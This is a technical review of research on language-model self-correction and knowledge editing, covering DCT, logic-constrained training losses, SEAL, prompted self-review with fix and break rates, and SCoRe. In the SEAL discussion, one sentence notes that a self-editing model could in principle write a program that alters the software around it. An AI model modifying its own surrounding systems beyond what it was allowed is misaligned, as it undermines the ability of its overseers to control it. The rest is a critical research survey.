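The program therefore rejects the seed, although the model alone would have accepted it. Finally, it trains the model on the statements it labelled true, in this case "spiders lay eggs". For true-or-false tasks, it also trains the model to label the rejected statements as false.

This is close to what REFLEX does, except that REFLEX leaves the weights unchanged and has to build a new graph for each question. DCT also shares ConCoRD's bias towards rejecting a belief when the model denies something that the belief entails. DCT will reject a seed rated at 0.9 if a single implication is rated at 0.05, since 0.9 × 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 0.95. If the seed doesn't actually entail that implication, DCT has rejected a well-supported belief for no reason.

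Invalid implications are common. Akyürek and colleagues read 100 generated implications and contradictions and found 74 valid. The second check kept 33 of the 100, of which 27 were valid. It therefore raised the valid share only from 74% to 82%, while discarding 47 valid statements.

When developers use DCT to insert a correction, they fix the seed as true, so the program only has to remove statements that conflict with it.

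### Can a model improve by training on its own statements?

All the experiments used Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. In one, the model generated its own seeds, so the only outside information was a few worked examples in the prompts. Its accuracy on the true-or-false claims in CREAK rose from 71.7% to 83.5%.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with the one for REFLEX, where consistency rose but accuracy did not. Training only on the seeds that the model rated as likely, without implications or contradictions, already gave 80.0%, which is not significantly lower. The table shows the same pattern on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false in each pair.

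| Training | Accepted both claims | Judged both correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Likely seeds only | 20.4% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Full DCT | 19.2% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Most of the gain thus came from training the model on statements it already considered likely. Part of that gain may have come from practice at the task, since the untrained model accepted both claims in over a third of the pairs. The logical step still had some value, as accuracy on the main set was only 77.5% when the researchers kept the implications and contradictions but did not check them for consistency.

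Akyürek and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a model can learn from its own answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.4, and that this probability averages 0.6 when the prompt includes a related question with its correct answer. Suppose also that the model's own answers to related questions are right at least 80% of the time. If the model trains on the answers it gives after reading its own related answers, the 0.4 should rise to at least 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

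The argument covers a simplified version of DCT without the consistency check, trained on unlimited data. The method should fail when the model's related answers are wrong more often or don't help much, because the guarantee then no longer holds. In the proof, the related answer has to raise the probability from 0.4 to at least 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 just to ensure that training does no harm.

### Can it spread a correction?

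The researchers used MQuAKE, a set of false facts with questions that require several steps. For example, if a model learns that the British prime minister has changed, it should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. The table shows the share of correct answers after different numbers of edits.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the new facts alone | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
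| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo (new facts stored as text) | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| DCT | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

DCT was the best of these methods, but it still failed on 85% of the questions after 1,000 edits. MEMIT almost stopped working as the edits accumulated. The results for ten edits come from only 30 questions per run.

For part of the training data, the model first listed facts related to the correction and then combined them with it. One edit changed the sport of Chauncey Billups, an American basketball player, to pesäpallo. The model recalled that pesäpallo is popular in Finland and concluded that Billups was born there.

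That conclusion isn't entailed. In samples of the generated implications, the researchers found that only 30% to 36% followed strictly, while 69% to 78% were plausible. DCT therefore trains a model on many guesses as if they were consequences. Hase and colleagues' objection applies fully here, because the edit leaves open where Billups was born.

Akyürek and colleagues also tested the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often can't answer who Karen Lawrence's child is. After ordinary training on such sentences, the model correctly answered 95.3% of the questions in the original direction and 2.2% in reverse. With DCT, it answered 87.9% and 48.3%. DCT helped less with descriptions, such as "the ninth chancellor of Germany is Olaf Scholz". The model answered 15.7% of those reversed questions with DCT and 3.0% without it.

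DCT improved performance in the reverse direction but lowered it by about seven points on the facts the model had learned directly. The researchers did not test whether DCT also damaged unrelated knowledge, so its side effects are largely unknown.

### Rules inside the training loss

A developer who already has reliable rules doesn't need the model to generate consequences. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) build the rules into the loss, the number that training minimizes.

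Consider the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let *p*₁ be the probability the model gives to "a daffodil is a flower" and *p*₂ the probability it gives to "a daffodil is mortal". The rule fails only if the first statement is true and the second false, so

loss = −log(1 − *p*₁(1 − *p*₂))

If *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.3, the rule holds with probability 0.37 and the loss is about 0.99. Raising *p*₂ to 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.20. But lowering *p*₁ to 0.2 instead cuts it to 0.15, so training could also satisfy the rule by lowering the probability the model assigns to a daffodil being a flower. Calanzone and colleagues therefore also use a version of the loss that fixes the premise to its known truth value.

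They first trained a 770-million-weight version of Macaw on BeliefBank, using part of a set of 1,072 facts about seven animals and plants, and tested it on 85 other animals and plants. Its F1 score for accuracy rose from 81 to 96, and its consistency rose from 83% to 99%. ConCoRD, which uses a solver, reached an F1 score of 91 and a consistency of 91% on the same model. The trained model needs no solver after training.

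Ordinary training on the same limited set of facts did very poorly, with an F1 score of 3, because about 90% of the facts were false statements and the model learned to reject nearly everything. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, since the rules gave it information that ordinary training lacked. When the researchers trained on 75% of all the available facts, ordinary training did just as well.

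They then trained Llama-2-7B with different rules. The table includes perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text, in this case from Wikipedia.

| Training | F1 for accuracy | Consistent on negations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 34% | 52.3 |
| Ordinary training on facts | 21 | 10% | 116.9 |
| Implication rules | 98 | 1% | 67.2 |
| Negation rules | 22 | 48% | 62.2 |
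| Both kinds of rule | 75 | 82% | 62.2 |

Training on implications alone made the model almost perfect on the facts, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation in 99% of cases. It would affirm both that an albatross is a bird and that it is not. A developer who checked only accuracy on the facts would have missed this inconsistency. Training on both kinds of rule gave the best balance.

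Calanzone and colleagues' method raised perplexity by 19% even with the best combination of rules, though they conclude that it doesn't harm fluency. Ordinary training raised perplexity far more. For Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, they report the same perplexity before and after using the method.

The benefits carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on facts and rules about six general categories, such as dogs and boats, the model's F1 score on 432 more specific categories rose from 21 to 72. But its consistency on reversed rules, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog", fell from 84% to 59%.

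### When the model writes its own training data

DCT uses the same prompts to generate implications whether or not the results turn out to be useful. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains the model to write implications it can learn from.

The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, an approach the researchers take from DCT. A program trains a copy of the model on the list, then tests the copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. The program does this for several lists and keeps the one whose copy answers the most questions correctly. It then trains the original model to produce lists like that one and repeats the process. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which other researchers use to teach models to revise their answers.

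On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, accuracy without access to the passage rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. Training data the model wrote itself also worked better than data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, so the stronger writer apparently didn't produce the more useful explanations for this model.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion weights, had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Here the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The researchers used only eight test puzzles, chosen because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do on harder puzzles.

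SEAL's reward creates a risk of forgetting because it counts only questions about the new passage. A list that teaches the passage well earns the full reward even if it erases other knowledge. A developer could add questions about older material to the reward, but would have to guess which older knowledge might be erased.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on SEAL using a newer model, Qwen3-8B. It notes that a model could in principle write any program to change itself, including one that alters the software around it. Both systems, however, limit the model to writing training data and choosing settings.

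### Where the correction comes from

These methods need both the corrected fact and its consequences, and they differ in which of these the model generates itself.

| Method | Corrected fact | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, MEND | Developer | Not supplied |
| DCT for updating | Developer | The model |
| DCT with its own seeds | The model | The model |
| Logic-based loss | Database | Rules from a database |
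| SEAL | Passage | The model, selected by questions with known answers |

Only DCT with the model's own seeds is self-correction in the strict sense, and Zweiger and colleagues doubt that such methods can achieve much. They argue that a model that learns from its own judgments is limited by those judgments, so they prefer to give it new material from outside.

Facts from an outside source don't remove the risk if the model still infers their consequences. In TeachMe, a user who noticed a false note could delete it. But if a model trains on the false conclusion that Billups was born in Finland, the developer has no note to delete and must notice the error in the model's answers, then change the weights again to correct it.

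## Asking a model to review its own answer

Editing or retraining a model only helps once someone has noticed a mistake. Intrinsic self-correction, which takes less effort, has the model look for errors in its own answer without outside help.

### What a review gains and loses

A review can make a wrong answer right, but it can also make a right answer wrong. If *A* is the share of answers that were right before the review, then

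new accuracy = *A* + (1 − *A*) × fix rate − *A* × break rate

The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and the break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then reviews its answers, correcting 20% of the wrong ones and changing 5% of the right ones to wrong. It corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers and loses 4 of the 80 right ones, so its accuracy stays at 80%, even though it corrects wrong answers at four times the rate it changes right ones to wrong.

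A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. The review breaks even when

break rate = fix rate × (1 − *A*) ÷ *A*

If a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers on review and starts at 50% accuracy, it can change up to 20% of its right answers to wrong ones before its overall accuracy falls. The limit is 5% at a starting accuracy of 80%, about 1% at 95%, and 0.2% at 99%.

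In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how often 29 open-weight models fixed wrong answers and broke right ones. Two of the results show how much starting accuracy matters, one on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) and the other on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages).

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the review | 17.4% | 89.3% |
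| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Right after the review | 43.0% | 88.2% |

The two models corrected their wrong answers at the same rate, and the smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the larger one. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 percentage points, while the larger model lost about one.

Across all the models, reviewing lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a set of questions about cause and effect. The procedure varied between models, so these results show the range of outcomes better than they rank the models.

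The change in accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers a review corrected and how many it made wrong. OLMo-3-7B got 533 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right both before and after review, because it never replaced an answer with a different one. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had four fewer right answers after its review, which corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong.

### What a fair test needs

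*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that several of the earlier, more encouraging reports of self-correction depended on how the researchers had set up their tests. A fair test must not use the answer key to decide when to stop revising, and its first prompt has to be as good as its review prompt. The revised answers also have to be more accurate than a majority vote among answers the model generates with the same amount of computation.

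Some earlier experiments stopped the revision as soon as the answer matched the answer key. This sets the break rate to zero, because the model never reviews a right answer. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and questions | First answer | With answer key | Without key, one review | Without key, two reviews |
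|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

All the gains from self-correction disappeared without the answer key. With the key, even random guessing would look like self-correction. If each question has five options, two guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers on average, raising GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's actual score with the key was barely higher than that.

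GPT-4 was tested on 200 GSM8K problems and got all but nine right before reviewing its answers. Even if the review had corrected all nine, accuracy would have fallen if it had also changed ten right answers to wrong ones.

GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA was probably due partly to the wording of the review prompt. The wrong options in this dataset often sound relevant, and Huang and colleagues think the prompt pushed the model towards another option. On arithmetic, they asked GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its score on 200 GSM8K problems fell by just one problem.

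Zhang tested the wording more systematically by giving 11 models five review prompts for the same first answers to BoolQ questions. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pressed the model to change its answer added more new errors than corrections.

An unclear first prompt can also make self-review look more effective than it is. Self-Refine, introduced by Madaan and colleagues in 2023, has a model repeatedly criticise and rewrite its own output. When the task was to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, they reported that Self-Refine raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt did not clearly state that the text had to include all of them, while the request for feedback did.

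When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, more than it had with Self-Refine. Applying Self-Refine to these texts lowered the figure to 75.1%.

A weak first attempt may also explain part of the largest gain in Zhang's data. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 17.4% of the GSM8K problems on its first attempt, while Llama 2, an older but larger model, solved 62% of Huang and colleagues' sample. A better first prompt might have given Llama-3.1-8B much of that improvement without any review.

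Reviewing also takes extra computation, which a model could instead use to answer the question several times and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of majority vote with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 solved each problem, read each other's solutions and revised their own. After two rounds, which took nine answers per problem, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K. A majority vote reached 88.2% with nine separate answers and 82.5% with three.

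The vote works as long as right answers agree with one another more often than wrong ones do. No copy has to judge whether an answer is right, so a debate or review that scores no higher than a vote gives no evidence that the model can recognise its mistakes.

Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2024 survey. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, they argued that studies of self-correction often overstate its benefits by using impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons.

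### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A model that reviews its work has to detect that there is an error, find the faulty step and replace it with a better one. A drop in accuracy doesn't show which of these three tasks the model failed at, so researchers have begun to test them separately.

For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains of thought from PaLM 2, a Google model. The chains came from tasks with clear rules, such as sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, and closing brackets in the right order. For most tasks, at least three people marked the first mistake in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked the chains for the bracket task.

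In one chain, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step left "hypochlorite" out of the ordered list, but the final answer included it and was correct.

GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding mistakes in reasoning chains. It identified the exact step with the mistake, or correctly classified the chain as free of mistakes, in 52.9% of cases, compared with at most 25% for PaLM 2. Checking each step separately led the models to find more mistakes but also to reject more sound chains, probably because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

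More recent research found similar trouble in mathematics. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions, and reports that they struggled even when shown a correct solution. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still fail to find the error in someone else's solution.

Tyen and colleagues then tested repair separately. They cut each faulty chain just before the marked mistake and had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there. For comparison, they did the same at random steps.

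| Task | Fix and break rates, true location | Fix and break rates, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% and 11.1% | 11.8% and 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% and 6.7% | 20.4% and 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% and 11.4% | 21.6% and 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% and 0% | 10.6% and 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% and 6.8% | 5.2% and 15.9% |

The true locations raised the fix rate on every task, so PaLM 2 could repair some mistakes it could not find. The program rewrote only chains with a marked mistake, so the labels also determined which chains stayed unchanged. Some of the advantage over random locations therefore comes from identifying which chains contain an error, as well as where the error is.

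Even with perfect labels, these repairs would not help a very accurate model. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the rates at which repairs fixed wrong answers and broke right ones on the object-tracking task would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%. These figures are only illustrative, because the repairs broke just three of 45 right answers, and a model with 99% accuracy might rarely reach a right answer through a faulty step.

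Tyen and colleagues also simulated less reliable error locations. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers broken once 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. But this guarantees a gain in overall accuracy only for a model that starts at 50% accuracy or less. A more accurate model would need more reliable locations to be sure of a gain.

### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

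In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then had each model review the solutions it had got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Detected | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |
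| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |

The most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the Accuracy-Correction Paradox and suggests that a stronger model makes fewer but "deeper" errors. On a second look, a model can easily fix an arithmetic slip but probably won't fix a misunderstanding of the problem.

The evidence for a paradox is weak because DeepSeek's fix rate is based on only five corrections out of 30 errors. Three more would have matched GPT-3.5's rate of 26.8%. A model with that true fix rate would fix five or fewer of 30 errors about 15% of the time by chance. Li's confidence intervals, 6% to 35% for DeepSeek and 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5, also overlap widely.

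The models were also reviewing errors on different problems. DeepSeek had solved most of the problems that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so the ones DeepSeek got wrong were probably harder on average. If a few of the 30 had a faulty question or official answer, no review could have fixed them. A fairer comparison would use problems that both models got wrong.

Li supports the explanation with a classification of the errors, in which 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But each model classified its own errors, which relies on the same skill at finding mistakes that the study was testing. DeepSeek's shares for the three types of error (44%, 33% and 22%) also don't fit any division of 30 errors. They do fit nine errors split into four, three and two, so the classification may cover only part of the sample.

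*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) nevertheless cites the paradox as a finding, without mentioning the small sample.

The fix rates also don't show which model would gain from a review, because Li never had the models review their right answers. Based on the table, a review would leave GPT-3.5's score unchanged if it turned 45 of the model's 332 right answers (13.6%) into wrong ones. For DeepSeek, it would take only five of 470 (1.1%), or 1.7% if DeepSeek had GPT-3.5's fix rate. The stronger model has little to gain from a review mainly because it has so few errors left, whether or not those errors are deeper.

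A model can have a high fix rate without reviewing its answers. Suppose it has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and it tries them all again without looking at its first answers. It will fix about 21 of the 30 it got wrong and break about 21 of the 70 it got right. The fix rate is 70%, but accuracy stays the same.

Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 errors although it had detected only 15. This may be because the request to check the solution probably led it to solve the problem again, and some of the new solutions were right. The detection figures should also be read with caution because all the solutions were wrong, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have detected 100% of the errors.

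Li's findings on hints about the location of an error appear to contradict those of Tyen and colleagues. Li states in the abstract that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with them and five without. The main difference between the studies is that Tyen and colleagues used error locations marked by people and a program, while Li used each model's own guess about where it had gone wrong.

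If the model guesses the wrong location for the error, it looks for a mistake in a sound step and may trust the faulty one. Tyen and colleagues also removed the mistake before PaLM 2 continued, whereas Li's models could still see the whole faulty solution, which may have led them to repeat the same reasoning. The two results are therefore compatible, because knowing where a mistake is helps models repair it, but they are poor at finding it themselves.

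### The same error from a user

A model may also have the knowledge to correct an error but not use it. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in text presented as the model's own, which the model could then continue.

Tsui used 286 very easy questions with simple errors, 1,313 GSM8K problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with faulty solutions by language models. For each model, he calculated

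blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) ÷ (accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was the user's, and in 20% when the error was its own, would have a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not specially trained to reason, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that allow this kind of test.

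The planted error is attributed to a different speaker and also appears at a different point in the conversation. The model has to reply to a user's message, but after its own answer it can just stop, as models normally do. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate these two differences. The blind spot therefore measures how rarely a model corrects itself unprompted, and asking it to review its answer might remove much of the blind spot.

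Tsui got a similar effect by adding the single word "Wait" after the planted error, which shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost matching DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79% with its reasoning mode off, compared with 89% with it on.

These results show that the models could correct many of the planted errors, but not that "Wait" improves answers in general. Every initial answer in the test was wrong, so *A* was zero and the break rate could not affect the result. Prompts that pressed models to switch did harm in Zhang's test, and "Wait" would also do harm in ordinary use if it made models doubt right answers.

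Tsui also examined errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he presented these errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models would often not have made the planted errors themselves, which may be why those were so much easier to correct. Tsui therefore warns against reading 64.5% as the rate at which models fail to correct themselves in practice.

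Training data may be part of the cause. Words such as "wait" and "however" are rare in the examples that developers commonly use to train ordinary chatbots, and the typical answer in those examples contains none. These words are much more common in training examples for reasoning models, which showed little or no blind spot.

### Which tasks gain

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* compares several methods on the same questions. The table shows the average accuracy of a group of models on four sets of about 100 questions each. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MATH contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K.

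| Method | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 18.6% | 86.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 16.5% | 92.0% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-Refine | 40.7% | 91.7% | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.4% | 92.2% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| RCI | 20.0% | 87.0% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Reflexion without tools | 19.3% | 67.6% | 65.0% | 63.9% |

In Chain-of-Verification, the model checks its answer by responding to a list of questions about it. In RCI, the model writes a general critique of its answer, and in Reflexion, it reflects on its earlier attempt.

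The most impressive gains are on GPQA, where Self-Refine more than doubled accuracy from 18.6%. But that starting point is suspicious because random guessing among four options would give 25%. A score below chance suggests that something besides a lack of knowledge lowered the first answers' scores, such as a format the scoring program could not read. A second attempt could fix this without finding any error in the reasoning.

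On GSM8K, Self-Refine gained about five points, but an ordinary chain of thought gained just as much with a single answer. The best evidence for reviewing comes from MATH, where Self-Refine gained almost seven points and the chain of thought gained none. Each set had around 100 questions, though, so differences of a few points are uncertain. Reflexion, which its developers designed to use outside feedback, did badly on most of the sets without it.

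*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* looks for tasks where a review is more likely to help. One is SAT, in which the model has to label variables true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A typical problem has 19 variables and 40 clauses, such as "*x*₁₄ or *x*₁₉". Finding the right labels is hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution one clause at a time.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is at the other extreme. It is a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, where checking an answer may require as much knowledge as finding it. The fix and break rates in the table can be calculated from the study's figures. The study's Gemini Pro results are from Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

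| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT fix and break rates | HLE accuracy | HLE fix and break rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% and 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% and 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% and 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% and 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% and under 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% and 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% and under 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% and 52% |
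| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% and 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% and 27% |

On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their errors and made almost none of their correct answers wrong. If a model checks each clause and all of them hold, there is good reason to keep the answer. If a clause fails, the check also locates the error, information that Tyen and colleagues had to supply.

On HLE, every model's accuracy rose slightly after review, but four of the five changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose only because they had so few right answers at first. If the questions have five options, random guessing would score 20%, which is more than these four scored before review, so replacing their answers at random would also have raised their accuracy. The study reports the right answers lost as a share of all questions, which never exceeds 13.25% and makes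 the losses look much less alarming.

The same study used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, to examine what makes a review useful. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy each task's answers were to check and how much reasoning the task required. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from a review, at 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means identical rankings. After a review, accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house but fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

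The BBEH prompts make these results hard to interpret. The first prompt told the model to answer with the exact word, number or letter, while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. The researchers checked that the later prompts added no information about the task, but permission to reason is itself an advantage.

The chance to reason would help most on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, which is also where the gains were largest. DeepSeek V3.1's rise from 35.3% to 47.0% on the questions without answer options may therefore come more from the added reasoning than from the review. The paper also acknowledges that the study has no comparison with a majority vote.

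Word games don't usually have one right move, so the review works more like a second opinion. In Codenames, each model had to find a clue that would lead a partner to three of six words. On review, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of cases, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved slightly.

In Wordle, where a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a review prompt that presented its first guess as another player's suggestion. The study doesn't test the same review with the guess presented as the model's own, but Tsui's results suggest that presenting it as another player's may help because the model then treats it as someone else's.

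Huang and colleagues likewise allow that reviewing may improve an answer's style or safety. A model can often identify a rude or inappropriate reply even when it can't determine whether its reasoning is sound.

### Reviews by stronger models

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the 2026 study of tasks, gained from reviewing its answers but had little room to improve. On the BBEH questions without options, its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%. It corrected about 9% of its wrong answers and changed about 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected 25% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.5% of its right ones, for a gain of about one point. At that rate of correction, its accuracy would have fallen if it had spoiled more than 4.8%.

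These break rates are far below those of GPT-3.5, so the claim that models cannot correct their reasoning now needs qualification. But a gain of one or two points is small given that the model must generate a critique and a second answer to every question, and a majority vote might have produced as large a gain.

Reasoning models may also gain less from reviewing their answers because they already check their work while writing the first one. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* found that self-correction brought such models only limited improvements and took a lot of time. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models' accuracy eventually fell as their self-correction grew longer. This is a correlation, and models may write more when a question is too hard for them.

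Reviewing only the answers that are likely to improve can preserve the corrections without making correct answers wrong. Zhang trained programs to select these answers using signs from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%.

On Corr2Cause, by contrast, reviewing every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the program that chose which answers to review left it at 56.1%. Zhang also tried choosing the best policy for each model and set of questions, with never reviewing as one option. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the surviving records can't confirm that all the test questions were separate from those used to set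 up the programs.

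## Training models to find and fix their own errors

Developers can train a model to review its work, so that it corrects more wrong answers and changes fewer right ones. Unlike a review prompt, this training changes the model itself. The obvious method is to train the model to imitate examples of successful corrections.

### Why imitating corrections teaches little

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried using imitation to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to correct its answers to problems from MATH. They had the model attempt each problem twice and built two kinds of training set from the results. For the first, which follows an earlier method called STaR, they kept only the cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. For the second, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong solutions with right ones to make artificial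 corrections. They also tried adding cases where both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone.

The table gives the results on 500 test problems. The fix and break rates can be calculated from the paper's figures. The last row is SCoRe, the researchers' own method.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
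| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right cases | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right cases | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training the model to imitate corrections hardly raised the share of wrong answers it fixed. When it trained only on successful corrections, it changed even more right answers to wrong ones, presumably because every first answer it had seen in training needed changing. Once the training data also included examples where both answers were right, it learned to keep its first answer. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". They measured how much the text changed between attempts and found that the trained models often made no edits.

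The other problem is that the examples contain old mistakes, and a model makes different ones once training has changed it. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of earlier first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. On programming tasks, Pair-SFT likewise raised a model's success at repairing faulty programs that PaLM 2 had written from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the model reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

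### SCoRe

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The model therefore always practises on its current mistakes. But it can still collapse, because it can earn the full reward either by improving its answer on the second attempt or by making the first attempt as good as possible and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts got better but the gap between them did not grow.

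SCoRe makes the second route less attractive, in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward for being right, and the model pays a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the untrained model. It can then gain only by learning to revise. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = *α* × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

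A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Ideally, *α* should be greater than 1. The table shows the totals for *α* = 2, a value chosen for illustration.

| First attempt → second attempt | Scores | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

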